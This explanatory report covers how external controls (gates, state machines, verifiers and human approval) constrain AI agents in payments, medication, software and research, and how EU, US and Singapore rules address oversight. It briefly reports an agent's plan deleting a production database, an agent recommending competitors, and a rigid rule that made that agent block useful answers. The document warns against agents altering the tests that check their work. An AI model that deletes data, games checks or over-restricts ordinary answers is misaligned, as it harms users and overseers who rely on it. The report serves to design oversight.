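The five questions lead to different mechanisms in different kinds of work.

| | Payments | Medication orders | Software changes behind tests and review | Open-ended research or writing |
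|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failure rate | Depends on cost, with a ceiling for large sums | A very low ceiling | Fairly high before release | High for a draft |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Sometimes, for a few days | Often not | Usually, except for lost or leaked data | Yes, until publication |
| Does the task state reveal the failure? | Mostly | For doses, allergies and missed orders | Rarely | Hardly ever |
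| Is there a specification worth enforcing? | Yes | Yes for limits, no for the choice of treatment | Partly, in the tests | No |
| Would someone notice in time? | Perhaps not before the accounts are due | Perhaps not before the patient is ill | Usually | Yes, if someone reads it carefully |
| Suitable mechanism | State machine, gate and payment keys | Gate for limits, and a clinician's approval | Verifier, with a gate for release and deletion | None, except limits on outside actions |

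**Payments** suit external control best, because most of what matters can be checked against records. Besides checking each refund, a gate can cap the total that an agent pays out in a day. A cap of 5,000 dollars limits how much the shop can lose before someone checks the accounts, even from mistakes that its other rules don't cover.

The message to the customer is harder to control, and it can cause harm. The Princeton University researchers cite a 2024 case against Air Canada that established that a company is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. They also describe a hypothetical airline agent that, in five identical attempts, approves a refund three times and denies it twice, which could expose the airline to claims from the customers it turned away. A shop can reduce both risks by having software insert the decision, amount and date from its records while the model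 writes the rest.

**Medication orders** need more than a gate. Suppose an agent prepares orders from a doctor's notes, and a child who weighs 20 kilograms needs 15 milligrams of a painkiller per kilogram, or 300 milligrams. If the agent misplaces the decimal point and writes 3,000, a gate that checks the dose against the child's recorded weight and the maximum dose per kilogram will reject the order. But if someone entered the weight in pounds, the record shows 44 kilograms and the gate will accept up to 660 milligrams, more than twice the right dose. The gate will also accept an order for the wrong drug if the dose is within the limit for that drug.

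A clinician therefore has to approve the order too. If the agent would write a dangerous order in 0.2% of cases and the gate catches 90% of them, a clinician who catches 95% of the rest reduces the rate to one in 100,000. If the clinician has come to trust the gate and catches only half of the rest, the rate is one in 10,000. Too many false alarms also make clinicians catch fewer dangerous orders, because people who see pointless warnings all day start to dismiss them unread.

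In a hospital, blocking a correct drug order can be as harmful as allowing a wrong one, since a patient may need the drug within minutes. The clinician must be able to override the gate and record a reason, but the agent must not be able to override it. Because a gate can't make an agent act, separate software should alert a nurse when a dose is due and nobody has ordered or given it.

**Software changes** need much less control while the agent works. A coding agent can edit a separate copy of the program in any order, because the change reaches users only after it passes the tests and a programmer accepts it. The Princeton University researchers credit this kind of review for the wide use of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. A state machine that prescribed how to repair a fault would cost money to maintain and would prevent few errors that the tests and the reviewer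 would miss.

If 80% of an agent's changes are right, and 5% of the wrong ones pass tests and review, about 1.2% of accepted changes will be faulty. That may be acceptable for the layout of a web page, which a programmer can restore in minutes, but not for the program that calculates refunds. The agent must also not be able to change the tests used to check its work.

Releasing a change to live systems and deleting stored data each need an external check first, because restoring the old program does not bring back data that a faulty new one deleted. The loss of the DataTalks.Club database showed the need for these checks.

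**Open-ended research and writing** usually don't need external state control, because a record of finished steps doesn't show whether an argument is sound or a paragraph is worth reading. Software can easily enforce a rule that every chapter must cite ten sources, but an agent can satisfy that rule with ten bad sources. Software can usefully check a few details, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited work. It can also stop the agent from publishing or emailing anything without permission.

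This works only if a knowledgeable person reads the result and can examine how the agent reached it. A company that plans to publish an agent's research without reading it has no good mechanism to use instead, because nobody has specified good research precisely enough for a program to check for it.

### What regulators require

Several of these mechanisms correspond to duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for "high-risk" AI systems. One group of these systems is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Another group is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably belongs to neither group, but an agent that assesses whether customers can buy on credit might belong to the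 first.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market on the relevant date will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant design change.

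Three articles of the Act matter most for agents:

- **Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy.
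- **Robustness.** The European Commission's *Article 15* requires consistent performance and as much resilience to errors as possible, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one option. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions.

Some of the duties in the articles are hard to meet with a model alone, although the articles do not mention state machines or gates or set a maximum failure rate. A model's own account of its work is not an automatic log. Stopping in a safe state also takes more than switching the agent off. If someone presses the stop button after a payment but before the agent has recorded it, an agent with only its context leaves the case half finished, whereas software that holds the task state can complete the record.

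The Act does require something very close to a gate in one area, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The European Commission text allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The logs of such systems must also show who checked each result.

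Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness may not be enough. Alexey Grigorev had read the plan that deleted his database and found it reasonable.

US banking regulators have so far left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models that banks use for purposes such as credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets. Another of the agencies, the OCC, states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software unless statistical, economic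 or financial theories underlie it. It therefore may not cover either an agent or a simple payment gate that a bank puts around it.

The guidance isn't enforceable even where it applies, and the OCC adds that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. Agents are still subject to some oversight, because a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* directs banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

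On 7 October 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover agents. They take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that the same regulator and a group of companies had already published a proposed framework for agents in July. The framework sets out how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record at every decision. Companies have applied it to payments, where agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits, according to Allen & Gledhill's article of the same title.

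### Salesforce's move to fixed rules

Salesforce, a large business software company, sells Agentforce, which companies use to build agents for customer service and other work. In Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), Salesforce describes customers who quickly built an agent on a plain language model and then could not use it widely. The agent held sensible conversations but did not reliably verify a user's identity first or follow their procedures. Salesforce responded with Agent Script, a language for writing the steps that must always happen.

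Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* explains that Agent Script turns instructions containing words such as "always", "before" and "never" into code. For example, when a customer asks to exchange a product, the script runs required actions around the model's part of the conversation.

The change led to a dispute about whether Salesforce had lost confidence in language models. The Information reported that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on them. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes executive Sanjna Parulekar as saying "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", and attributes the decline to the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backing away from language models.

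Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models reason less consistently as procedures become more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare. Salesforce therefore uses the model to understand the customer and hold the conversation, and fixed logic to carry out the procedure. One customer, the recruitment company Adecco, divides the work this way when its agents assess job candidates, so the conversation can vary while the steps of the assessment stay the same.

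Salesforce's accounts are good evidence of what a large supplier found its customers needed. They only weakly support conclusions about how much the fixed steps help, because Salesforce sells the product and gives no failure rates from before and after the change. The accounts also describe models from 2025, which developers have since replaced.

Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a fixed rule that failed. The company's own customer service agent had begun to recommend competitors' software, so Salesforce added a rule that the agent must never mention another company's product. The agent then became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce got better results when it replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

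This result was predictable from the five questions. A bad recommendation does little harm, and staff can correct it once they notice. Whether mentioning a competitor is a mistake depends on what the customer asked, so it can't be determined from the task state, and the rule blocked many good answers along with the bad ones. An identity check is the opposite in nearly every respect. The login record shows whether the customer has been verified, and nobody can take back a customer's details once a stranger has them.

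Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove themselves. Giving agents more freedom over time makes sense for running a sales quiz, another of the company's early problems. It makes less sense for the identity check, which banks still require when customers speak to their most experienced staff.
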